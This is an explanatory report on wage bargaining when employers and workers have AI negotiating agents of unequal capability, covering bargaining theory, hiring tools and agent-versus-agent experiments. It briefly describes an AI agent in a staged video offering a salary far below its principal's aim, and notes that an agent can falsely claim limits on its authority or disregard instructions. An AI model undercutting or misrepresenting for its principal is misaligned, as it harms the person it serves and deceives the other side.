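# Bargaining when only one side of a labor negotiation has capable AI agents

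## How pay is bargained and where AI agents enter

Employers and workers bargain over pay, other terms of a job, and disputes that arise after the job begins. Either side can now use a negotiating agent, an AI system that makes or answers offers on someone's behalf. These agents usually run on a large language model (software that learns from vast amounts of text and can hold a conversation). The person or organization an agent acts for is its principal, and the side it bargains against is the counterparty. A capability gap exists when one side's agent bargains better than the other's or when only one side has an agent. The employer usually has the better agent. Researchers have seldom tested unequal agents in real labor negotiations, so most claims about the effect on wages rest on indirect evidence: bargaining theory, laboratory games, trials of pay information, and the record of unions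 and pay software.

In October 2026 a video of two agents discussing a salary drew more than five million views. Its creator, who publishes on YouTube as Graham Dot Zip, joined a call with an AI recruiter called Pat and brought his own agent, Victor, to represent him. Scoop Upworthy's *Man realized his interviewer was an AI bot* (2026) has the fullest account of the numbers. Pat gave a range of $85,000 to $95,000 for the marketing job. Victor replied that Graham would be "very comfortable around 60,000", $25,000 below the bottom of that range. Graham then asked for $140,000 to $150,000.

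Scoop Upworthy presented this as a real interview, but it was not. Graham told the fact-checking site Lead Stories, for *Video Of AI Recruiter Job Interview With AI Agent Representing Applicant* (2026), that his videos are parody and "staged but not scripted", meaning that he does not take part in real interviews but does not give the AI its lines. Lead Stories confirms the $60,000 figure, but the recruiter's range comes only from Scoop Upworthy. No job was at stake, but an AI agent did improvise an offer far below what its principal wanted. One clip that a comedian chose to publish cannot show how often agents do this. Neither account reports what Graham had told Victor about pay beforehand, and an agent with no target can easily ask for too little.

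### The range of possible wages

Suppose an employer would pay a particular worker at most $80,000 a year, and the lowest pay she would accept for the job, her reservation wage, is $60,000. Any wage between those limits leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this range is called the bargaining zone. The surplus, or total gain from the deal, is the $20,000 difference between the limits. At a wage *w*, the worker gains *w* − $60,000 and the employer gains $80,000 − *w*, which add up to $20,000 whatever *w* is. At $70,000, they split the surplus evenly. At $64,000, she gets $4,000, a fifth of the surplus, and the employer gets $16,000.

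Both limits depend on outside options, which are what each side gets if the talks fail. Hers might be her present job, another offer, or more months of searching. If a rival firm offers her $68,000 for a job she likes just as well, her reservation wage rises to $68,000 and only $12,000 remains to bargain over. If the employer finds an equally good candidate who would come for $72,000, its limit drops to $72,000. With both changes, the zone is $4,000 wide. If the rival firm had offered $83,000 instead, there would be no zone, and she would do better to end the talks however skilled her negotiator was.

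Neither side normally knows the other's limit, and much of haggling is trying to learn it while hiding one's own. If a worker's agent tells the employer that the worker would be comfortable at $60,000, it gives up nearly the whole surplus, because the employer then has little reason to offer more.

Employers and workers also bargain over terms other than wages. If a worker values two days a week at home at $5,000 a year, and the arrangement costs the employer $1,000, agreeing to it adds $4,000 to the surplus. A capable agent might therefore help its principal by finding such trades, which can benefit both sides, or by winning a larger share of the existing surplus at the other side's expense.

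### Posted pay, haggling, unions and disputes

Many workers never negotiate their pay. With posted pay, the employer sets a wage and the applicant accepts or declines the job. If the employer in the example posts $66,000, it alone decides how the surplus is split, with $14,000 going to the firm and $6,000 to the worker. Gig platforms often work this way, with software setting the pay.

Individual haggling begins when an applicant answers an offer with a counteroffer. *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) cites a 2012 survey by Hall and Krueger in which roughly a third of US employees bargained over their wages, more of them in high-skill jobs. Cullen and her co-authors also followed job seekers in the US tech sector. Among those who were given neither encouragement nor discounted coaching, 47.6% of the people with an offer tried to negotiate, and 48.2% of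 those who tried got more. So about 23 in every 100 people with an offer negotiated a better one. These were well-paid professionals, earning $221,347 a year on average, so the figures are weak evidence about shop or warehouse staff.

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates one contract for a whole group. For 500 workers in the same position as the one in the example, the surplus is $10 million a year, and if talks fail, the result may be a strike or a lockout rather than one unfilled post. Many countries also impose legal duties on both sides in collective bargaining that don't apply to an employer negotiating with a single applicant.

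Dispute resolution comes later, when the parties disagree about what one owes the other. Say the worker took the job at $70,000 and claims that the employer promised her a $10,000 bonus. Both sides think she has an even chance of winning before an arbitrator (a private judge whose ruling they have agreed to accept), and each would spend $2,000 on the case. On average, a hearing would gain her $3,000, the expected $5,000 less her costs, and would cost the employer $7,000, the same $5,000 plus its own costs. Both would therefore do better with any settlement between $3,000 and $7,000. Because the outside option is a ruling, an agent that predicts rulings well has an advantage even if it is a mediocre negotiator.

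### Why the employer often starts ahead

Employers often have more bargaining power than workers even without AI. When few firms within commuting distance hire for a worker's skill, her outside option is poor, so her reservation wage is low. Economists call the extreme case, a market with a single buyer of labor, monopsony.

Employers also bargain far more often than workers do. A firm that hires 200 people a year and pays each of them $1,000 less saves $200,000 in the first year, which would pay for specialists, salary surveys or a better negotiating agent. Each applicant has only $1,000 at stake. The firm can also tolerate a few failed negotiations, since each leaves one vacancy among many, while the applicant may be left with no income.

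A firm also knows what it pays everyone on its staff and what earlier applicants accepted, while applicants mostly guess. The share of US job ads that show the employer's pay rose from 18.4% in February 2020 to 57.8% in September 2024, according to figures from the job site Indeed cited in *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026), a report by OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. The report also cites Jäger and colleagues (2024), who found that workers judge what they could earn elsewhere by what they earn now. Workers whose pay would change by about 10% if they switched jobs expected a change of about 1%.

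Applied to the example, this means a worker who earns $60,000 and could get $66,000 at another firm believes she could get only $60,600. Her reservation wage is therefore about $5,400 too low, and the employer profits from the error without having to bargain.

Fear of asking has a similar effect. The negotiation coaches Cullen and colleagues questioned named fear of retaliation as a key barrier. A few of the job seekers had seen an offer withdrawn or a relationship with an employer sour. Employers in that market made 40% of their initial offers verbally, which lets them withhold the written offer without formally retracting anything.

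### What an AI can do in the talks

An AI can have more or less authority in a negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles by who makes the move and who checks it. An adviser proposes a move and the user decides. A coach comments on the user's own move before the user submits it. A delegate makes moves on its own, without the user checking them.

Suppose the employer offers the worker $64,000. An adviser would suggest a counteroffer of $75,000, which she could send, change or ignore. If she had drafted a request for $66,000, a coach would point out that she was asking for very little. A delegate would send the counteroffer without consulting her and might accept the employer's reply. Victor, in the video, was a delegate, although his principal was in the room.

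In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 243 people tried three kinds of AI help in a trading game. More preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%). If workers feel the same about negotiating their salaries, many will make the final decision themselves. An employer with thousands of applicants has a stronger reason to delegate to an AI agent.

Companies do not always use these terms in the same sense. Jack & Jill, a recruiting company, advertises "salary negotiation coaching" with a mock-up in which its AI hears of a $128,000 offer and tells the candidate to counter at $148,000. By the definitions above, this AI is an adviser. The employer accepts the counteroffer in the mock-up, but the example is advertising, not a record of a real negotiation.

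Unlike all of these, a pay-setting algorithm computes an offer or a wage from data, such as the job title, the location and what similar people have accepted, and it need not communicate with anyone. The $64,000 might have come from such an algorithm. If the employer treats that number as final, even an excellent agent on the worker's side can only help her decide whether to take it. An employer can also combine the two, using an algorithm to set the opening offer and the ceiling and an agent to negotiate.

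### How two sides can be unequal

The simplest capability gap is one in which one side has no agent. The worker reads the $64,000 offer without help, while the employer's system has drafted replies to every counteroffer she is likely to make.

A gap can also exist when both sides have agents, if one agent runs on a weaker model. The weaker agent might concede too early, miss a trade that would suit both sides, or reveal its principal's limit.

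Two agents running on the same model can still be unequal if one has better data. Imagine the employer's agent has records of 300 earlier applicants and estimates the worker's reservation wage at between $58,000 and $62,000. Her agent has only public salary pages and estimates the employer's limit at between $65,000 and $95,000. The employer can offer $63,000 and be fairly sure she will take it. Her agent cannot tell whether $75,000 is a modest request or one the employer would never meet. Surveillance data, gathered by observing a person or drawing inferences about them (from browsing, debts or location, for example), could narrow the employer's estimate further.

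What would help a worker depends on which of these gaps she faces. A subscription to the best available model would help if she had no agent or a poor one, but it would do much less to offset the 300 records. The gaps can also favor different sides, as when an applicant with a better model faces a firm with better data.

### What employers and job seekers use now

Employers have so far brought AI mainly into the interview, before pay negotiations begin. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, reported in *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) that 63% of active job seekers said an AI had interviewed them, up 13 percentage points in six months. The figure covers the survey's 1,200 US respondents, although Lead Stories applied it to the full five-country sample of 2,950. About 70% said nobody had clearly told them in advance that an AI would assess them. In the AI interviews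 that the economist Brian Jabarian described in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), however, the AI identified itself at the start and human recruiters reviewed each interview.

An interview of this kind can still affect the wage. *VoiceAI agents* (2025), from the staffing firm Horizontal Talent, describes the firm's AI recruiter, Alex, which screens people as soon as they apply. Alex asks about location, contract or permanent work, and target salary, and then summarizes the call. An applicant who gives a target of $62,000 has told the employer, before it makes any offer, most of what it would want to know when negotiating pay. Human recruiters apparently still handle the negotiation itself. CloudTalk, which sells AI voice software, writes that such platforms hand offer negotiation over to them, but a vendor's description of its market is weak evidence of what employers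 do.

AI is less common in setting pay. *HR Professionals Cautious About Using AI Tools for Pay Benchmarking* (2026) reports a survey by Payscale, a seller of pay data, in which 19% of respondents had used AI in the previous six months to compare pay with the market and 8% had used it to recommend raises. An interview published by WorldatWork, an association of pay specialists, similarly describes growing use, but with most organizations at an early or moderate stage.

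Job seekers mostly use AI to look things up. OpenAI counted nearly 3 million messages a day about pay from US users of consumer ChatGPT in January and February 2026. Of the messages it sorted by type, 26.3% asked for calculations, such as converting an hourly wage to a yearly one. Another 18.5% asked about pay for a specific role and 11.0% about a specific role at a named company, which people might ask before negotiating a salary. None of the categories covers negotiation, so we can't tell from the count how many people also used ChatGPT as an adviser. Those who do may not all get the same advice. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) found that leading models recommended higher salaries to men than to equivalent women.

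A few companies offer candidates their own AI agents. One of them, Dex, is a start-up whose AI "talent agent" runs on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It charges employers 20% to 30% of a hired candidate's salary, according to Fortune (2026). At 20%, Dex would earn $12,000 if the worker in the example signed at $60,000 and $14,000 if she signed at $70,000. She would gain $10,000 a year from the higher salary, while Dex would gain $2,000 once and would earn nothing if the deal fell through. A firm paid this way has good reason to find her a job but little reason to risk the job for a higher salary. Human recruiters on commission have the same incentives, and the arithmetic does not show that Dex acts on them.

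Jack & Jill supplies an agent to each side, Jack for the candidate and Jill for the employer. The company charges 10% of first-year base salary, again only on a successful hire. Two agents from one company may be evenly matched in skill, but the candidate has to trust that what she tells Jack about her lowest acceptable wage does not reach Jill.

The employer will not always be the better-equipped side. A restaurant owner who hires one manager every few years has no pay department and no records of earlier applicants, and may never have used a negotiating agent. A candidate with a strong model and good knowledge of local salaries could find out that the owner would pay up to $80,000, then settle at $78,000 and take nine-tenths of the surplus. A national union with research staff and contracts from a hundred similar workplaces could have the same advantage over a firm of twenty people.

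## What bargaining theory predicts when one side is more capable

In most bargaining models, the wage depends on what each side could get elsewhere, how much it loses from delay, what it knows about the other side, and whether it can commit to a position, but not directly on negotiating skill. A more capable agent changes the wage in these models only by changing one of those conditions. The size of the effect depends heavily on which condition changes, and in some cases the more capable side does worse.

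### Dividing a surplus that both sides can see

In the earlier example, the worker's reservation wage is $60,000 and the employer would pay her up to $80,000. Suppose each knows both figures. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, such as treating two sides in identical positions alike. He proved that the only rule that meets them all is to choose the wage that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. For a wage *w*, that product is (*w* − 60,000) × (80,000 − *w*), which is largest at $70,000, an even split.

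Many economists add a bargaining weight for the worker, β, between 0 and 1, and maximize (*w* − 60,000)^β × (80,000 − *w*)^(1−β) instead. The answer is *w* = 60,000 + 20,000β, so a weight of 0.3 gives a wage of $66,000. The formula takes β as given, so β is not necessarily a measure of how good the worker's agent is. Explaining a low wage by a low weight is circular if the wage is the only evidence for the weight. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made a similar complaint about the phrase "bargaining skill". He argued that skill is always an advantage only if it is defined as whatever wins, and that intelligence and debating ability can be handicaps.

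The limits in the formula are easier to connect with AI. If an agent finds the worker a rival offer that raises her reservation wage to $68,000, the even split rises from $70,000 to $74,000. An agent could also correct a mistaken belief about her options. If she could get $66,000 elsewhere but believes she could get only $60,600, she would settle at $70,300 under an even split. Correcting her belief would raise that to $73,000. An adviser could do this just by looking up local salaries, even if it were a poor negotiator.

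Attitudes to risk also affect the split. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always brings more risk that the talks break down. The side that dislikes risk more gets the smaller share, as it does under Nash's rule. Suppose the worker values a gain at its square root, so that she would be as happy with a certain $5,000 as with an even chance of $20,000, while the employer, with many posts to fill, cares only about averages. Under Nash's rule, the wage then drops to about $66,700. A delegate that doesn't depend on the wage could bargain as if it were indifferent to risk, which might win her more on average, but she would still be without a job if the talks failed.

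### Patience and the cost of another round

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, replaced Nash's conditions with a procedure. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts or makes a counteroffer. They take turns until one accepts. Both sides lose by delaying, and in the best-known version a number *d* measures each side's patience. If *d* is 0.95, a gain of $10,000 agreed one round later is worth $9,500 now.

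The solution comes from asking what each side would get by waiting. Write *d1* for the patience of the side that proposes first, *d2* for the other side's, *x* for the first side's share when it proposes and *y* for the other side's share when it proposes. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the responder could get by refusing. So the first proposer leaves the other side *d2·y*, which means that *x* = 1 − *d2·y*, and by the same reasoning *y* = 1 − *d1·x*. Together these give

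*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1·d2*).

If both sides have a patience of 0.95 and the employer moves first, the employer gets 51.3% of the $20,000 surplus and pays about $69,700. If the worker moved first, the wage would be about $70,300, so moving first makes little difference. Patience matters much more. If the worker's patience falls to 0.90, perhaps because her savings are running out, the employer gets 69% and pays about $66,200.

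When rounds follow each other very quickly, the advantage of moving first disappears. The bargaining weight, which sets the split, then depends only on how fast each side's gains lose value. A worker whose gains lose 10% of their value in the time that the employer's lose 5% gets a weight of about 0.33 and a wage of about $66,500.

Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost per round. Suppose each exchange of offers costs the employer $50 and the worker $100. If the employer moves first, it takes the whole surplus and pays $60,000. With the costs reversed, it would keep only $50 of the surplus and the worker would earn $79,950. The model therefore implies a very strong position for an employer whose software haggles for pennies against a worker who gives up an evening for each email. But there is reason to doubt it as a forecast, because changing which side has the $50 higher cost moves the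 wage by almost $20,000.

Outside offers can also be worth less under this procedure than under Nash's rule. Suppose the worker can keep her present job, worth $60,000 to her, during the talks and can leave at any time for a rival's $68,000. If $68,000 is her fallback in Nash's formula, she gets $74,000. In the alternating game with equal patience, she still gets about $69,700, because both sides know she would not give that up for $68,000. A rival offer of $73,000 would raise her wage only to $73,000. So an agent that searches for other jobs might help its principal a lot or not at all, depending on whether it finds offers good enough to take.

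The prediction is less definite for people who already work for the employer. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), the two sides can affect each other's income while they disagree, as a workforce can by refusing overtime. The negotiation can then have several equilibria instead of the single one in Rubinstein's model.

The game also fits language-model agents poorly in other ways. A round takes them seconds, and any loss from delay falls on the principal, not the software. The principal can also tell its agent to act more patient than the principal really is. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared nine models with the theoretical solution of a related game, in which a buyer who knows the demand for a product bargains with a seller who does not. In theory, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. Buyers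 got 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. The more patient side did better, as the theory predicts, but the splits were closer to even than predicted. If agents negotiating salaries behaved the same way, an impatient worker would lose less than the $3,500 calculated above.

### Predicting what a worker will accept

Employers rarely know a worker's reservation wage, and predicting it better is perhaps the most direct way for AI to help them. Suppose a job is worth $80,000 to an employer no matter who fills it, and applicants' reservation wages are spread evenly between $50,000 and $80,000. The employer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

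An offer of *w* attracts a fraction (*w* − 50,000)/30,000 of applicants, and the employer gains 80,000 − *w* on each one it hires. Its average gain per applicant is the product of the two, which is highest at $65,000. At that offer, half of the applicants accept, and the employer gains $15,000 on each of them, or $7,500 per applicant. The applicants gain $3,750 on average, counting those who refuse as gaining nothing.

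If software tells the employer only whether an applicant is in the lower or upper half of the range, the employer still offers $65,000 to the lower half. It offers $72,500 to the upper half, none of whom it would have hired before, and half of them accept. No applicant is worse off, and some now have a job they wanted. With finer predictions, however, applicants are worse off on average than they were without the software.

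| What the employer knows | Share hired | Employer's average gain | Applicants' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full range | 50% | $7,500 | $3,750 |
| Which half | 75% | $9,380 | $4,690 |
| Which quarter | 87.5% | $11,720 | $3,050 |
| The exact figure | 100% | $15,000 | $0 |

When the employer knows which quarter of the range an applicant's minimum salary falls in, it offers $57,500, $65,000, $72,500 or $76,250. An applicant who would have worked for $52,000 now gets $57,500 instead of $65,000. When the employer knows each applicant's exact minimum, it offers that amount. Every applicant is then hired, but none is better off than she would have been with her best alternative. Applicants with the worst alternatives lose the most, because $65,000 was furthest above their minimum.

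If the worker's own agent reveals her reservation wage, the employer may not need to predict it. An employer that would have offered $65,000 to someone with a reservation wage of $55,000 then offers $55,000, so the disclosure costs her $10,000. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a simulated user, is designed to measure this loss. The counterparty follows a script in which its concessions depend on what the agent reveals, so a researcher can run the same negotiation with and without the disclosure and compare the results.

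### What the data could do in other hands

The turnaround in the table is one case of a general result. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) studied a monopolist that uses information about its customers to charge different groups different prices. They proved that the outcome has only three limits. Customers cannot end up worse off than if they bought nothing, because they can refuse to buy. The monopolist cannot earn less than it would at its best single price, because it can ignore the data. The customers' and monopolist's combined gains cannot exceed the total gains available from trade. Every combination of gains within those limits is possible under some way of grouping the customers. An employer that makes take-it-or-leave-it wage offers faces the same problem, except that it is buying labor instead of selling a product.

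In the wage example, the employer must gain at least $7,500 on average, and the two sides' combined average gain can't exceed $15,000. Applicants could therefore gain anywhere from $0 to $7,500 on average. The top of that range is twice what they gain when the employer has no data.

A smaller example shows how data can help workers at no cost to the employer. Of 600 applicants for jobs worth $80,000 each to the employer, 300 would accept $60,000 and 300 need $75,000. With no data, the employer offers $60,000, hires 300 people and gains $6 million, while the workers gain nothing. Now suppose someone sorts the applicants into two groups, one with all 300 who need $75,000 and 100 who would accept $60,000, and the other with the remaining 200. In the mixed group, the employer gains $2 million whether it offers $75,000 and makes $5,000 on each of 400 people, or offers $60,000 and makes $20,000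 on each of 100. If it offers $75,000 to the mixed group and $60,000 to the other, it hires all 600 applicants and still gains $6 million, while 100 workers get $15,000 more than they needed. If the employer knew each applicant's minimum, it would gain $7.5 million and the workers would gain nothing.

Nobody who worked for the employer would sort the applicants this way. Bergemann and his co-authors point out that a company selling its data to firms would want to sell as much of it as possible, and that customers get their best outcome only if the intermediary is trying to help them. Even then, people have a reason to hide what they would accept, because the intermediary has to put some of them in the better group and identical others in the worse one. When an employer owns the prediction software, the bottom row of the table is a better guide to the employer's aims than the second row.

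The theorem still holds, although Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in a supporting claim, which was that any outcome with randomized prices has an equivalent in which each group faces one fixed price. A more serious limitation is that the original model has one product and varies only the price. Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, found that with several products, customers can be sure of getting all the gains from better information only if the seller's best plan is always to offer just the best product. Employers can offer different packages of pay, hours and remote work, and an applicant's choice among them reveals something about her, so the outcome that most favors workers may not be achievable.

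Barring an employer from using some of its data would restore part of what workers lose. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) examines sellers that can see a customer's type but must offer the same distribution of prices to people with different protected characteristics. Customers keep some of the gains, as they would if the seller knew less, but the gains go to different customers. Prohibiting the use of information therefore doesn't have quite the same effect as never collecting it.

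The wage example also unrealistically assumes that every applicant is worth $80,000. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) estimated workers' reservation wages and the value of what they produced when paid by the hour. That value exceeded the reservation wage for 55% of workers. A fully informed employer would hire only those workers, whereas in the example perfect prediction gives everyone a job. Perfect prediction would also help the employer avoid workers who cost more than they produce, a gain that does not come out of anyone's existing wage.

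Above all, the results depend on the offer being final. Suppose the employer knows the worker would accept $60,000, but her agent knows the employer would pay $80,000, and the agent can make counteroffers. Nash's rule again gives $70,000, so the employer's prediction gets it no more than an even split. To take the whole surplus, the employer must also convince her that it will not improve its offer, because a worker who expects a better offer tomorrow will refuse today's. This is hard when the employer's agent can send another offer in a few seconds at no cost.

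### Binding oneself to a position

Schelling studied how a negotiator makes an offer final. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he will not do it, and if the seller knows about the bet, she can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained $4,000 by giving up his freedom to concede. If both sides commit to incompatible demands at once, there is no sale.

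Employing an agent can have the same effect as the bet. Suppose the employer's agent cannot offer more than $62,000, the only manager who could raise the limit is away until after the offer expires, and the worker knows this. She takes the $62,000 because her only alternative is her present $60,000. Even a skillful agent would have had to bargain with her if it had permission to go to $80,000.

An employer can gain by instructing its agent not to exceed a set salary, but the instructions have to be hard to change, and the job candidate has to be able to see that they are. If she can't, she can reason that the employer would rather pay $70,000 than leave the post empty, and that it has probably told its agent so, whatever the agent claims. She then holds out for more. An employer that expects this will want its agent to have some room to raise the offer, so her suspicion is right. Economists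 have found some games in which even hidden instructions help the side that gives them, but the simpler reasoning applies to most offers from a chatbot. An AI agent can write that it has no authority to go above $62,000 whether or not that is true. Showing her the prompt (the written instructions the model works from) would not prove that the limit is firm, because the employer could edit the prompt afterward or overrule its agent.

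An instruction also does not bind a model that follows it unreliably. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money. The newer models almost always obeyed, but in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract. A payroll system that blocks contracts above $62,000 or a published pay scale would be a much better commitment than a sentence in a prompt, and neither requires a capable AI.

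Reputation can also make an offer final, which gives employers a clear advantage. Schelling observed that a negotiator can refuse a concession more convincingly when it would have to make the same concession in many other negotiations. A firm hiring 200 people a year can argue this way, while an applicant usually cannot, though a union can. Schelling described union leaders who persuade their members before wage talks that the company could pay $2 an hour, so the leaders would lose their positions if they came back with $1.60. A company whose agents represent thousands of job seekers could perhaps build a similar reputation, but only by letting some deals fail, which a company paid like Dex would be reluctant to do.

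Later economists modeled the cost of backing down. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, both sides announce a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each side decides whether to stick to its own or pay a cost to accept the other's. Neither knows beforehand how high its cost will be. Both may therefore demand a lot, hoping the other will find it easier to back down, and the talks can fail even when a deal would have suited both. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, changed the model so that both sides know the costs, which rise with the size of the concession. If backing down costs each side $1 for every $1 it concedes, any wage between about $66,700 and $73,300 is a possible outcome in the running example. If it costs the employer $4 and the worker still $1, the range falls to between about $63,300 and $66,700. If both costs are very high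 but in the same ratio, the only possible outcome is $64,000. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, again found that only one split is possible when concessions are very costly, and also found that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

A recruiter who has to justify every exception to a superior has a reason not to back down. An AI agent has no such reason unless the employer gives it one, so replacing the recruiter with a more capable and more flexible agent might weaken the employer's position.

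Visible commitments on both sides need not end in deadlock. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which each player hires a delegate under a contract that everyone can see. They showed that suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome (one that could not be improved for one player without harming the other) the only equilibrium. In the wage example, delegates with public instructions could avoid wasting the surplus, but $61,000 and $79,000 are equally efficient, and the theorem does not determine which wage they would agree on.

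All of this work on commitment also assumes that delegates do what their contracts reward. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) drops the assumption that the delegate is loyal and asks when a principal does best to tell it the truth. The answer involves a three-way tension between binding the delegate, leaving it capable, and making honesty worthwhile for its principal. For example, a worker who suspects that her agent will settle for too little might tell it that she needs $68,000 when she would accept $60,000, and then lose a $66,000 job that she wanted. The evidence on how delegation changes the principals themselves is also mixed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games through a programmed agent, but other work in which delegation led to more selfish behavior and even cheating.

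### Deals that secrecy prevents

When both sides have secrets, some worthwhile deals fail however well the two sides bargain. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know their own limit but not the other's, when a deal might or might not be worthwhile. They proved that no procedure can produce every worthwhile deal and no others if each side may refuse to take part, each acts in its own interest, and nobody subsidizes them. The proof covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including any that a future AI might invent.

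Bargaining is difficult because each side has a reason to misstate its limit. Suppose the worker's reservation wage and the employer's limit could each be anything from $50,000 to $80,000, with every figure equally likely. Under one procedure, both name a figure at the same time, and if the employer's is higher, they settle halfway between. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a worker with a reservation wage of $62,000 asks for $65,500, and an employer with a limit of $68,000 offers $64,500. They reach no deal, although one would have been worth $6,000 in total. If the employer's limit had been $71,000, it would have offered $66,500 and they would have settled at $66,000.

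In this example a deal happens only when it is worth at least $7,500, and no other procedure has a higher average gain. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, calculate that the two sides realize 84% of the possible gains and lose the other 16% to secrecy. They also point out that the rules sometimes require both sides to walk away even though their figures reveal that a deal would be worthwhile. This happens about 22% of the time. The two sides would be tempted to keep talking, but if they expected to, they would name different figures to begin with. Similar reasoning helps explain strikes, which can be a costly way for one side to show that its position is strong.

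If a third party fixed the wage at $65,000 and let each side take it or leave it, the two would still realize 75% of the possible gains. At least in this example, the best possible haggling would add only nine percentage points, so better agents on both sides could add no more than that by haggling alone. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved more generally that some fixed price always realizes at least half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

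The theorem no longer applies if an agent finds out the other side's limit, because that limit is then no longer secret. This happened in the last row of the earlier table, where the employer hired everyone and kept all the gains. Better prediction may therefore create more jobs but leave workers a smaller share of the surplus.

The theorem has other exceptions that matter for wages. One applies when both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. If the worker would certainly accept less than $65,000 and the employer would certainly pay more, a wage of $65,000 suits them both and no worthwhile deal is lost. Ausubel and his co-authors add that secrecy about patience, unlike secrecy about limits, need not prevent any deals, and that the losses shrink quickly as more buyers and sellers enter the market. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that every worthwhile deal can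 be possible when the value people place on money depends on how much they have. That is surely true of a salary, which may be most of a household's income.

Language-model agents may also break the theorem's assumptions by failing to protect their principals' interests. An agent that reveals its principal's reservation wage will close more deals than theory allows, because it does not bluff. An agent that accepts offers below that wage will also close more deals than theory allows. A high rate of agreement between AI agents therefore doesn't show that they bargain well.

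### When a limited player gains

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, Gilboa and Samet study two players who meet repeatedly. The strong player can follow any strategy, while the weak player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the strong player can experiment without doing permanent damage. Its best plan, whichever machine it faces, is to learn how the machine works and then choose the best response.

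The weak player can exploit this by choosing the right program. Suppose a worker renegotiates her pay at regular intervals through a crude program that rejects anything below $75,000, whatever the employer says or threatens. The employer's much more capable agent offers $62,000, then $68,000, and eventually learns that the program will never accept less than $75,000. The employer then pays $75,000, because it still gains $5,000 and would gain nothing by refusing. The worker gets three-quarters of the surplus because her program cannot learn to accept less. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail. It resembles Schelling's commitment, except that the worker doesn't have to convince the employer that her program won't concede, since the employer can find that out by making offers.

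The result reverses when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet showed that in such games the strong player can hold the machine to the payoff it can guarantee itself. Wage talks are only partly like that, because a failed negotiation hurts both sides, which gives the stubborn program its power. If a law or contract guaranteed a deal and left only the split to settle, the more capable agent would have the advantage again.

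Most job applicants cannot rely on the trick. It works only if the two sides deal repeatedly, so that the employer has time to learn what the program will accept, and if the employer has no good alternative. If an equally good candidate would take the job for $72,000, a program that rejects anything below $75,000 gets its user nothing. The program must also be unable to adapt, which is hardly true of a language model that reads the employer's arguments and composes a reply. A fixed minimum in ordinary code, which the model cannot override, would come closer.

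Employers can use the same weakness more easily than workers can. A pay-setting algorithm that cannot receive counteroffers is a very limited bargainer, and that limit helps the employer in the same way that the worker's inflexible program helps her.

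## Experiments in which agents of unequal strength bargain with each other

Bargaining theory mostly leaves out skill, so it doesn't show how much a worker would lose if her agent ran on a weaker language model than her employer's. Several research teams have measured this difference for ordinary goods by having agents haggle and changing the model on one side. When both models come from the same company, the more capable one usually gets the better price. Capability predicts the result much less reliably when the models come from different companies, and some settings in an agent's instructions affect the split more than the choice of model does.

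### What a better model gains

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained over people's real belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its own employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100. Afterward, the company gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

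The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program cycled through them at random, and the agent whose turn it was could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees delegated the trading entirely to their agents and could not step in or approve anything.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people later handed over the goods, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees answered a survey before learning which market was real or how the four differed.

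The same person could have Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same items to sell and the same instructions, so differences between people cannot explain the results. On average, a person made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Forty-four items sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold it for $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Items listed by Opus were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, though that difference could be due to chance.

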